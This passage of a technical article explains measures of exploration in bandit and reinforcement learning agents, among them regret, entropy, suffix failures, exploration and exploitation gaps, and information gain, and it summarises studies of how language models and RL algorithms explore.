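An algorithm can have low regret in a hundred test runs and still suffer a huge loss in another run after an unlucky start. So some researchers also examine the record of the agent's choices in each run to see how many options it tried and whether it ever returned to one that gave poor results at first.

### Scores from a ten-day record

Suppose a rover looks for water by drilling at one of five sites each day. Sites A and B are in the north, C is in the east, D in the south and E in the west. The rover scores 1 for a wet hole and 0 for a dry one.

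| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | A | B | A | A | C | A | A | B | A | A |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The simplest score is the number of distinct actions the agent tried, which is three out of five. State coverage is the share of all states that the agent visited. If each region counts as a state, the rover visited two of four, so its coverage is 50%.

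Entropy measures how evenly the agent spread its visits. If p is the share of visits that went to each option, then

Entropy = −(sum over all options of p × log₂(p))

The rover's shares were 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, which gives an entropy of 1.16 bits. The entropy would be 0 if the rover had drilled only at A, and 2.32 bits if it had drilled equally often at all five sites.

The share of greedy choices is the fraction of rounds in which the agent picked the option with the best average so far. From day 2 onwards, that option was always A. The rover chose A on six of those nine days, so its share is 67%.

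The first three scores depend only on visit counts, so, like regret, they stay the same if the agent makes the same choices in a different order. Researchers can calculate them without knowing the optimal return, which regret requires. But aimless behaviour also scores well. A rover that picked its site at random every day would eventually try every site and have nearly the highest possible entropy, while drilling four out of five holes at sites other than the best one.

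### A bad explorer with a good score

These statistics became useful when researchers started to test large language models, programs trained to predict text, on bandit problems. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their main bandit problem had five arms. The best arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, a gap of 0.2.

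In each round, the model received a prompt with a description of the problem and the results so far, and replied with its next choice. It had no other way to learn. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the prompt in five ways:

- The arms were either buttons to press or advertisements to show to users.
- The wording was neutral or hinted that the model should balance exploration and exploitation.
- The history was a raw list of rounds or a summary with each arm's count and average.
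- The model answered at once or reasoned step by step first.
- It named one arm or gave a probability for each, from which a program then drew the choice.

This makes 32 prompt designs. Each run took 100 queries, one per round, so testing the GPT models was expensive. GPT-3.5 alone took about 200,000 queries. In the main tests, Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 20 runs per setting with GPT-3.5 and 10 with GPT-4, which cost about ten times as much. They also limited Llama 2 to 10 runs, although it was practically free, because it consistently did worse.

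Ten or twenty runs are too few to compare rewards reliably. Over 100 rounds, luck typically changes the total reward by about 5, while always choosing the best arm instead of an inferior one adds only 20. The researchers therefore looked for signs of poor exploration that would show up in short tests.

A run has a suffix failure from round t if the agent never picks the best arm in round t or later. The suffix failure frequency is the share of runs with a suffix failure, usually with t set halfway through the run. An agent that has abandoned the best arm gets no new data about it, so running the agent longer may not help. The rover's record has a suffix failure over the last five days if C is the best site, but not if B is, because the rover went back to B on day 8. To identify a suffix failure, a researcher therefore has to know which arm is best, but not how much better it is than the others.

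MinFrac is the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm, averaged over runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues multiply it by the number of arms, so that 1 means the agent chose all the arms equally often and 0 means it left at least one arm untried in every run. A high value late in a run is a sign of the opposite failure, in which the agent keeps trying every arm and never settles on the better ones.

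The table compares three GPT-4 settings with standard algorithms. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the expected result of always choosing an inferior arm and 1 is the expected result of always choosing the best arm.

| | Median reward | Suffix failures | 5 × MinFrac | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy algorithm | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
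| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4, most successful prompt | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 earned more reward than Thompson sampling, although in half of its runs it never chose the best arm after the midpoint. One reason is that 100 rounds are too few for exploration to make up for the reward it loses. The Lai-Robbins formula, which is reliable only for long runs, gives about 57 pulls of each inferior arm, or 227 in total, so Thompson sampling was still losing reward to exploration when the test ended. GPT-4 tended to commit to an arm early, choosing the best arm almost every time in some runs and almost never in others. It lost very little reward in the runs where it committed to the best arm.

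The median can also mislead when runs fall into a good group and a bad group, because it depends on which group happens to contain the middle run. The greedy algorithm's median reward was 0.40 over 100 rounds and 0.60 over 200 rounds in a second test, although its rate of suffix failures hardly changed. With only ten runs of GPT-4, a 0.16 difference from Thompson sampling could easily be chance.

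A longer test reverses the order. Judging by the medians, Thompson sampling had a regret of about 10.6 after 100 rounds and 16.4 after 200, so the second hundred rounds added only about 6. An agent that commits to the best arm in half of its runs and to an inferior one in the rest adds an average of 10 every hundred rounds. Regret revealed GPT-4's poor exploration only in a test five times as long, in which Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the basic prompt 20 times for 500 rounds. More than 60% of the runs had suffix failures, and GPT-4's average reward was well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

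The only setting that avoided both failures on this problem combined GPT-4 with the button scenario, the hint about exploration, the summarised history and a repeated reminder to reason step by step. Over 40 runs of 200 rounds, it abandoned the best arm (a suffix failure) in 3% of runs. Replacing the summary with the raw history raised this to 12%, but here too the setting with more suffix failures earned more, with a median reward of 0.65 against 0.54.

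### What the other statistics miss

Suffix failures can't identify an agent that explores too much. When GPT-4 gave probabilities under the basic prompt, it had no suffix failures, but it spread its choices so evenly that it earned less than the greedy algorithm. An agent choosing at random would also have almost no suffix failures, with a 5 × MinFrac of about 0.74 and an expected reward of only 0.2.

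A single MinFrac value is hard to interpret. It was 0.41 for the GPT-4 setting that explored too much and 0.33 for the successful one, with no clear cutoff between them. The trend is more informative. In a test of 200 rounds, MinFrac fell steadily for UCB and Thompson sampling but not for GPT-4 with probabilities.

The share of greedy choices can be a misleading measure of exploration, because an agent can also make a non-greedy choice by sticking with an arm whose average has become poor, and it learns little from this. GPT-4 with the basic prompt made fewer greedy choices than Thompson sampling, but that does not necessarily mean it explored more. Measures that compare an agent with a perfect exploiter are better at distinguishing exploration from sticking with a poor arm.

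Identifying bad explorers from single decisions would take much less computation than identifying them from whole runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-3.5 50 histories of 30 rounds each and recording how often it chose the arm with the best average reward and how often it chose the least-pulled arm. The results depended heavily on which algorithm had produced the histories. UCB, a standard algorithm, chose the least-pulled arm 46% of the time on histories of random choices but only 9% of the time on histories it had produced itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged that two settings of GPT-3.5 were within the range of the standard algorithms, although both had explored badly in full runs.

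Bad exploration can also go undetected on an easy problem. On a version with four arms and a gap of 0.5, most GPT-4 settings behaved much like the greedy algorithm but still avoided suffix failures and earned high rewards.

### Newer language models

Two studies from 2026 report regret alongside statistics on exploration. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested whether the names of the arms affect how much a model explores. In the simplest problem, three arms gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The models were OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and each condition had ten runs of ten turns.

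In one condition, the arms were named "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward". These names were either correct or misleading, with the highest and lowest swapped. The table gives results for a scenario in which the model recommends clothes to customers. Regret is a fraction of the largest possible loss, so 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst.

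| | Arms tried, correct names | Regret | Arms tried, misleading names | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| Gemini | 3.0 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 0.22 |

OLMo chose the arm called "Highest Reward" in every turn of every run, so its regret was the lowest possible with correct names and the highest possible with misleading ones. With correct names, Gemini had more regret than OLMo because it checked the other arms. Trying each arm once adds 25 + 50 = 75 of regret out of a possible 500, or 0.15 of the maximum. A researcher who tested the models only with correct names would rank them in the wrong order for any task where the names might mislead.

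Austin and colleagues then added a warning about misleading names and an instruction to explore. OLMo now tried all three arms in nearly every run. Its regret rose from 0 to 0.16 with correct names and fell from 1 to 0.25 with misleading ones.

They also subtracted 100 from every reward, so the arms gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75. This doesn't change the regret of any list of choices, but OLMo now tried an average of 2.0 arms when the names were correct and 2.5 when they were misleading. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models evaluate rewards on a scale learned from their training text, on which a negative number is bad.

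Counting the arms tried works well here because the rewards had no noise, so one pull revealed an arm's value. The count can be useless when rewards are noisy. For example, the greedy algorithm in the 2024 study tried every arm once and still abandoned the best one in about half of its runs. Austin and colleagues caution that ten runs per condition are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the arms with other agents. In each of 50 rounds, a model passed an arithmetic question to one of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt included each peer's record and a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

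Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to choose one peer nearly every time within a run, and in many runs it was the worse one. UCB spread its choices more and usually favoured the better peer. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models, but much less consistently than UCB.

The models favored one peer just as strongly when both peers were right half the time. Regret is then zero whatever the agent does, so the pattern shows up only in the counts. But uneven choices between equal arms are weak evidence of bad exploration, since Thompson sampling often produces them too. Better evidence comes from runs in which a model stayed with a clearly worse peer, as Qwen2.5-7B often did even when that peer was right 10% of the time and the other 50%.

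In another test with success rates of 60% and 40%, Choi and colleagues measured the lock-in rate, the share of runs in which the agent chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. They also gave Qwen2.5-7B different amounts of help with UCB.

| | Lock-in rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 50% | 20.0 |
| Prompt with the UCB formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Prompt with UCB scores already calculated | 0% | 9.9 |
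| UCB without a language model | 0% | 9.8 |

Regret could not exceed 10 over 50 rounds with a gap of 0.2, so these figures must come from longer runs or use a different scale, and only their relative sizes are informative. The two measures give the same order, but the lock-in rate also shows what the mistake was. The model could act on UCB scores but often failed to calculate them from the formula.

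In a more realistic test, four models worked on graduate-level science questions and chose which peer to consult. GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 cases. We can't tell from the count alone whether this was a mistake, because an agent that has found the best peer should keep choosing it. In another test, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held a different passage of text, and the copies with the relevant passages changed from question to question, so no single peer could be the right choice for long. The agents still often stuck to one peer, and their regret was higher than random choice would have produced. An algorithm that Choi and colleagues built around a UCB-style bonus spread its choices more widely and had lower regret.

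### Coverage of large state spaces

An experimenter can easily count pulls of five arms, but a robot's state may consist of dozens of continuous measurements, so the robot hardly ever visits exactly the same state twice. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2020) compared four ways to measure coverage in such cases in *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?* They generated artificial data with 25 dimensions so they would know how widely the points were spread.

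The first measure divides the space into bins and counts how many contain data. In 25 dimensions, even two bins per dimension give 2²⁵ bins, or about 34 million. A tight cluster of points around the centre can then fall into as many bins as points spread over the whole space. Hollenstein and colleagues found the measure useless in high dimensions.

The second takes the smallest box that contains all the data and averages the lengths of its sides. Two small clusters in opposite corners score almost the maximum, even though the agent has never visited the space between them. The third adds up the variance in each dimension and has a similar flaw. On a line from 0 to 1, evenly spread points have a variance of 0.083. An agent that has seen only the two ends, equally often, has a variance of 0.25, which is three times as high.

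Hollenstein and colleagues proposed a fourth measure, based on the KL divergence between the data and an even spread over the space. It reaches its maximum of 0 when coverage is perfectly even. The divergence has to be estimated, and the results depend on the estimator. Only one of their two estimators reflected the loss of coverage when they let the data pile up against the edges of the space, but the other seemed to do better when they moved two clusters apart.

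Even coverage is ideal under this measure, but an agent that knows roughly where its goal is should search there. For such cases, Hollenstein and colleagues recommend comparing the data to a different distribution.

Random behaviour also covers states less effectively than it covers arms. A random agent soon tries every arm of a bandit, but in a corridor where it steps forward or back with equal probability, it takes about 400 steps on average to reach a door 20 steps away. High state coverage can therefore be evidence of purposeful exploration in an MDP, depending on how hard the states are to reach.

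Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, measured coverage in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. They analysed how 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal. For comparison, they trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each. NovelD earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar states, APT for visiting diverse states, and the third kind mainly for unlocking achievements, such as making a pickaxe. A fourth agent acted at random.

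Adults visited more of the map per game and unlocked more achievements than either the children or the agents trained on novelty and diversity. The agent trained on achievements unlocked about as many per game as adults, on average. The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps to reach similar performance.

Lidayan and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the states each player visited. They defined a state by what the player was facing and carrying, and whether health or another status level had just risen. Position did not count, so a long walk across empty land would increase map coverage but hardly affect entropy. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how they defined a state. The entropy of the rover's record also depends on this definition. It is 1.16 bits if each site is a state and 0.47 bits if each region is.

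Human players with higher entropy tended to unlock more achievements. This may be partly due to how entropy was defined, since making a new tool both unlocks an achievement and puts the player in a new state. A measure of information gain based on how often players had tried each action in each state did not correlate with achievements in the same way. Players could raise this measure by trying many actions that had no effect.

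APT's reward was an estimate of entropy, yet APT had lower entropy than the other trained agents. This may be because APT used its own learned description of the states, in which different things counted as diverse.

### The path from the first policy to the last

The measures so far summarise an agent's visits. *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024) instead tracks how the agent's policy changes during training. It represents each policy as a distribution, the share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. The distance between two policies, called an optimal transport distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share moved times how far it moves.

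Nkhumise and colleagues first called their measure the Exploration Index and later the effort of sequential learning:

Exploration Index = total distance between successive policies / direct distance from the first policy to the last

For example, suppose each policy keeps an agent at one point of a corridor. The first policy stays at 0, the second at 3, the third at 1, and the last and best at 4. The path is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 long and the direct distance is 4, so the index is 8/4 = 2. An agent that went straight from the first policy to the last would have an index of 1. A low index therefore indicates efficient exploration rather than a large amount of it.

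Another measure is the share of movement that brings the policy closer to the optimal one. In the example, the moves from 0 to 3 and from 1 to 4 do this, and they make up 6 of the 8 units of movement, or 75%.

These distances are only loosely related to regret. If similar actions in similar states have similar rewards, regret is at most a constant times the sum of the policies' distances from the optimal one. But low regret doesn't imply small distances, because an agent can take a long path through equally good policies without losing any reward.

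Nkhumise and colleagues tested seven algorithms on small grids, with 80 runs of each. On a 5-by-5 grid with frequent rewards, UCRL, an optimistic algorithm for MDPs, had the highest index. It kept switching between very different policies even after finding good ones. Greedy Q-learning reached a good policy fastest, partly because its random initial Q-values made it try different actions at first. SAC, a neural-network method that encourages random actions, was the slowest, although its index was lower than greedy Q-learning's.

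A high index can also mean that an agent learned little. On a grid with rare rewards, the versions of Q-learning reliably found the best route in only 5% to 15% of runs. Many runs ended with a policy close to the initial one, which made the direct distance small and the index very large. A low index doesn't guarantee success. On a 15-by-15 grid, SAC had a low median index but succeeded in only 21% of runs.

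Like regret, the index needs an optimal policy as a reference, and researchers have to estimate that policy when the agent never finds one. The index also depends on when researchers decide that training has finished. An agent that keeps switching between good policies has a higher index if training ends only after 50 perfect updates in a row instead of five. The index also counts all movement between policies as exploration, but in neural-network methods such as SAC, some of that movement comes from randomness in the training itself.

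## Splitting a score into losses from exploration and from exploitation

An agent can lose reward because it lacks information, or because it has it and doesn't use it. Suppose two doctors now give every patient the standard treatment, so each loses 0.25 per patient. The hasty doctor gave up on the new treatment after one failure. The stubborn doctor tried both treatments on 200 patients each, found that the new one worked better, and went back to the standard one anyway.

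To tell these cases apart, imagine handing each doctor's records to a perfect exploiter, who makes the best possible use of them. With the hasty doctor's records, the exploiter would also choose the standard treatment and lose 0.25 per patient. With the stubborn doctor's records, the exploiter would switch to the new treatment and lose nothing. The hasty doctor's loss is therefore due to exploration and the stubborn doctor's to exploitation.

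### The exploration gap and the exploitation gap

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, turn this idea into a formula for tasks that are divided into episodes and involve no chance. Let R(agent) be the agent's return in an episode, R(exploiter) the highest return possible with the information the agent has by the end of it, and R(best) the highest return possible with full knowledge of the environment. Then

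Exploration gap = R(best) − R(exploiter)

Exploitation gap = R(exploiter) − R(agent)

R(exploiter) cancels when the gaps are added, so their sum is the regret for the episode.

In the paper's example, the best possible return is 15. The agent first follows the best route it knows and then tries an unfamiliar path that yields a low return but reveals a better route.

| | R(agent) | R(exploiter) | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Regret |
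|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the known route | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Tries a new path | 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The agent has learned more, so the exploration gap falls from 6 to 3, but regret doubles from 6 to 12.

A large exploitation gap doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. The agent gave up 6 to explore in the second episode, since it could have earned 9 again. It missed the other 3 because it didn't know about the better route until it tried the new path. To find out whether the agent exploits badly, a researcher would have to run another episode in which the agent tries only to earn reward, and see whether it gets 12.

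### Language models in rooms and mazes

Grams and colleagues calculated both gaps for eleven language models from 2023 and 2024. In a task called Treasure Rooms, a model moved through a grid of rooms, some of which contained balls worth 1 to 10 points. It could collect up to three balls per episode and had just enough moves to reach the furthest room. The layout stayed the same across episodes, and the model had access to its earlier moves. The prompt included instructions to explore and gather information about the balls. After each episode, a program calculated the best route among the balls the model had found so far.

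The table gives results for the last episode, averaged over grids of different sizes. Regret and the gaps are fractions of the highest possible return.

| | Regret | Exploitation gap | Exploration gap | State coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 58% |
| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 54% |
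| Llama 3.1 (smallest version) | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 37% |
| Random moves | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 69% |

GPT-4o and o1-mini had almost the same regret for opposite reasons. GPT-4o mostly collected balls it already knew about and missed many of the valuable ones. By the last episode, o1-mini had found nearly everything it needed for the best route, but it was still exploring. Since the prompt asked for exploration, o1-mini did the task better. Llama 3.1 had about the same regret as an agent that moved at random, but the random agent found more of the available reward.

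Only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had significantly smaller exploration gaps than the random agent. For the other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was larger or the difference could have been chance. No model covered 90% of the states. They kept returning to places, especially those where they had found high rewards early on. All of the models did worse in a second task, where they explored mazes with sparser rewards and early choices mattered more. These results come from only five runs per environment for each closed model and ten for each open one.

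The split can also show whether a change of prompt improves exploration enough to justify the reward lost. When Grams and colleagues gave Mistral Large a prompt that told it to explore but didn't mention the task, its exploitation gap grew while its exploration gap stayed about the same, so it gave up more reward without finding a better route.

### Exploring or confirming

When measurements are noisy, an agent can test the best option and still not recognise it. Karim and Keon (2026) studied this in *Explore or Confirm?* using Wellocate, a simulated laboratory search for a good protein. Each of the 160,000 candidates is a string of four letters, with 20 possible letters in each position. Each has a true value that the agent never sees, and the highest is 8.762.

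The agent starts with one candidate whose value it knows. It has 15 rounds of four measurements, 60 in total, and can use each one to try a new candidate or re-test an old one. The error in a reading has a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value, and about 15% of measurements fail. Only the top 7% of candidates work. If the agent orders any other candidate, the simulation rejects the order and the agent has to choose a replacement. After three rejected replacements, the agent loses the measurement. At the end, the agent picks one candidate.

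The pick's shortfall from 8.762 is its simple regret. Karim and Keon split it into two parts:

Exploration loss = 8.762 − true value of the best candidate measured

Selection loss = true value of the best candidate measured − true value of the pick

The five language models in the experiment had no tools and no memory except the history in the prompt. The baseline is a simple program called the guessing rule. Each round, it re-tests its best candidate once and uses its other measurements on untried candidates one letter away. The table shows average results on a randomly generated set of true values, called the grid.

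| | Share of measurements spent on re-tests | Value of pick | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash made equally good picks, with a simple regret of about 1.07, for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash used so much of its budget on re-tests that it tried only three or four candidates. It almost always picked the best of them, but none was very good. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried many more candidates and found better ones, but often didn't pick the best of them. In 78% of its searches, it had measured its pick only once. A single reading of a candidate worth 8 is typically off by about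 0.6, so the highest reading often comes from a lucky measurement rather than the best candidate.

The two models' picks differed widely in value on real data. Karim and Keon used GB1, a protein for which biologists have measured nearly every variant at four positions. They scrambled the letters so that no model could answer from memory, and scaled the values so that the best was again 8.762. Gemini 3.1 Pro's picks were now worth 4.90 on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's only 1.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro had measured about 47 different candidates per search, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about four.

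Limited exploration lowers the score only slightly on the grid because the starting candidate is already worth 6.87. The best candidates there are also so close in value that noise easily puts them in the wrong order. The ten best differ by less than a third of the typical measurement error, whereas the ten best on GB1 differ by about three times that error. One reading is therefore usually enough to rank the best GB1 candidates, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection loss fell to 0.10. Nearly all of its shortfall, 3.76, came from exploration.

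Trying more candidates does not always produce a better pick. On PhoQ, another protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash's picks were worth 2.13, against 1.72 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Karim and Keon let Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason at length on the grid, both tried about four to seven more candidates per search, but their exploration losses rose. Judged by the number of candidates tried, they would have seemed to be exploring better.

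### Whether the split identifies the cause

If the split correctly identifies why a model lost value, a remedy for one kind of loss should help only the models that have it. Karim and Keon tested this by giving models a list of ten untried candidates that a simple statistical model had chosen based on the readings so far. On GB1, the list raised the value of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and DeepSeek V3.1's picks by more than three units, almost entirely by reducing exploration loss. It made no detectable difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's picks.

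On the grid, the same list helped Gemini 2.5 Flash much less. Its best measured candidate improved by 0.17, but its selection loss rose by 0.13. Both losses depend on how the agent divides the same 60 measurements, so reducing one can increase the other.

The heavy re-testers seem to have run out of ideas for new candidates. A summary of their readings or a description of how the grid works changed their share of re-tests by at most five percentage points, while the list cut it by 18 to 31 points. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploration and exploitation in separate tasks and found that language models can suggest good options to explore when the options have meaningful names. Wellocate's scrambled letters have no meaning, which may partly explain why the models ran out of candidates.

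Karim and Keon replayed Gemini 3.1 Pro's searches on the grid but used the last round to re-test its leading candidates, which recovered about 23% of its selection loss. They also kept its original readings and made the picks with a statistical rule that gave less weight to candidates with few readings. This improved the picks by only 0.004, which suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro was already choosing about as well as its readings allowed.

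Most of its selection loss may therefore be due to missing information. The best candidate measured is a demanding standard, because nobody could reliably identify it from noisy readings. If the standard were the best pick possible from the same readings, as in the gaps defined by Grams and colleagues, a decision not to re-test would count as poor exploration. The same search can thus have a large or small exploration loss, depending on whether the perfect exploiter is given the true values or only the readings.

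### Learned policies and the best experience

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network trained on the agent's experience. An agent might find a good way to play a video game and still fail to learn it, because the network is difficult to train. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tries to find out whether poor exploration or this difficulty in training holds these agents back.

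Nobody can calculate the best policy an agent could learn from millions of frames of a video game, so Berseth substitutes the experience-optimal policy, which replays the sequence of actions that earned the agent's highest return so far. Practical sub-optimality is the difference between that return and the average return of the learned policy. A large difference means the agent has found good behaviour that it can't repeat. If the difference is small and performance is still poor, the agent needs to explore better.

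Replaying a sequence of actions only works if the game involves no chance. For other games, Berseth uses the average return of the best 5% of episodes, either from all of training or from the recent experience the agent still has stored.

The experiments used two common algorithms, DQN and PPO, with four runs of each experiment. In difficult environments, the agent's best experience typically had two to three times the return of its learned policy. On five Atari games, the learned policies improved on their untrained versions by only about a third as much as their best episodes did. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for being hard to explore, the learned policy scored close to zero on average, although the agent had repeatedly had much better episodes. In HalfCheetah, an easier task in which a simulated robot learns to run, the best experience and the learned policy had almost the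 same return.

Berseth then added RND, a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The best experience improved more than the learned policy did, so the gap between them grew. Researchers who looked only at the learned policy's score would therefore underestimate how much the bonus had helped exploration. Larger networks also widened the gap between the best experience and the learned policy.

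Two algorithms can score the same if one finds good behaviour but fails to learn it, while the other learns well from mediocre experience. Berseth considers the second algorithm better because it would benefit more from better data. But the first may be more useful if researchers can store its data and train another network on it later.

Part of the difference may come from randomness rather than from how well the network learns. Suppose an agent has learned an optimal policy for a game of chance, with returns that average 100 and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. The best 5% of its episodes average about 141, so the agent seems to fall 41 short even though no policy could do better on average. DQN also takes random actions to explore, which can ruin a good run. When Berseth switched these off in a simplified version of Breakout, the learned policy came close to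 the average of the best 5% of episodes. But a large difference remained in a version of Space Invaders with no randomness in either the game or the policy, so randomness doesn't explain all of it.

The substitute can also be too low. Suppose an agent finds a good first half of a route in one episode and a good second half in another. A perfect exploiter would combine them, but the experience-optimal policy can only replay one of the two episodes. The difference would then be too small, and some of the loss from exploitation would be wrongly attributed to a lack of exploration.

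### When no perfect exploiter is available

The split is most reliable in small, deterministic environments with a known best return. Grams and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect exploiter is too hard to calculate in many other environments. They tried replacing theirs with a language model, Llama 3.3, but the results were too unreliable because the model could fail to use information the agent had collected. In environments that involve chance, an agent can also have a lucky episode and earn more than the exploiter's expected return, which makes the exploitation gap negative.

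*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a perfect exploiter by looking for moves that no reasonable strategy would make. In the test, an agent explores a map to locate tasks, some of which it can complete only after others. At each step, a program lists the places worth going to, which are unexplored squares and tasks that are ready to complete. A move is an error if it takes the agent no closer to any of these places, or if the agent is going round in circles.

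If no known task is ready, the agent has to explore, so the program counts a mistake as an exploration error. If the final task is ready, a mistake is an exploitation error. When both exploring and completing a task would be reasonable, a mistake counts as both, so the split doesn't fully separate the two kinds of error.

Across 13 language models, those with fewer exploration errors succeeded much more often (R² = 0.947 on a logarithmic scale), while exploitation errors had almost no relation to success (R² = 0.006). The design of the test partly explains this, because an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every map but explored differently. In the second half of a run, Gemini explored more new squares on its way to the goal, while Claude tended to go straight there.

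Regret still depends on the reward function after it is split. Suppose an agent in Treasure Rooms has found balls worth 10, 9 and 8, can collect all three, and has never entered the other rooms, where no ball is worth more than 7. Its exploration gap is zero. If one of the unseen balls were worth 10 instead, and the agent could collect it along with the known 10 and 9, the gap would be 2, even though the agent had visited the same rooms and learned the same things.

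## Measuring what an agent has learned

Because the exploration gap depends on rewards the agent has never seen, some researchers try to measure the agent's knowledge itself. Counting how many different things the agent has seen isn't enough, because an agent can keep seeing new things and learn nothing from them.

### The noisy television

In a thought experiment called the noisy-TV problem, a curious agent watches a television that shows random static. Every frame is new and unpredictable, and watching more frames won't help the agent predict the next one. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by adding a television to a simulated maze, along with an action that changed the channel. The agents earned an intrinsic reward, which an agent generates for itself, whenever their predictions were wrong. The experiment confirmed that randomness can be a problem for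 such agents.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) attributes the problem to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent collects more, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains. Bonuses for surprise or novelty reward the agent for both.

*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) compared seven intrinsic rewards on three grid puzzles, with five runs each. On one puzzle, APT, which rewards visits to diverse states, succeeded about twice as often as the next best method. With an added source of random observations that the agent could influence, APT and four other methods dropped to almost no successes on all three puzzles. The other two kept working. Both train several neural networks to predict what happens next, and reward the agent for going where the networks disagree. On pure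 noise the networks end up making the same prediction, so the reward disappears. Even without the noise, the entropy of an agent's visits did not predict how well it did.

### Information gain

Information gain is the expected reduction in an agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in:

Information gain = entropy of beliefs before − expected entropy of beliefs after

Suppose a prize is behind one of four doors, all equally likely. The agent's uncertainty is log₂(4) = 2 bits. If it opens a door, it finds the prize with probability 1/4 and gains the full 2 bits. Otherwise three doors are left and the agent's uncertainty falls to log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits, so it gains 0.42 bits. The expected gain is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits.

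This number also equals the entropy of the observation minus the entropy it would still have for someone who knew the environment. For the door, this is 0.81 − 0 = 0.81 bits. For a television that shows one of 1,024 pictures at random, it is 10 − 10 = 0 bits.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced an agent that maximises information gain, and showed that it learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) compared it with agents that seek unlikely observations. In an environment where a dispenser was the only source of randomness, those agents stayed at the dispenser, while the information-seeking agent moved at random once it had nothing left to learn. If the entropy of the prior is finite, there is only a finite amount to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically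 Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses this to prove that an agent that explores in proportion to its expected information gain eventually has its exploration die out.

Calculating information gain requires a prior over possible environments that is updated after each observation. Joseph and colleagues note that this is intractable for deep networks, so they measure disagreement between a few networks instead. Hou and colleagues reward the agent for how much its predictions improve after each round of training. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero.

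### Exploration potential

A bit of information counts the same whether or not it helps the agent earn reward. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, proposed a measure that counts only uncertainty that affects the value of a policy that might be optimal:

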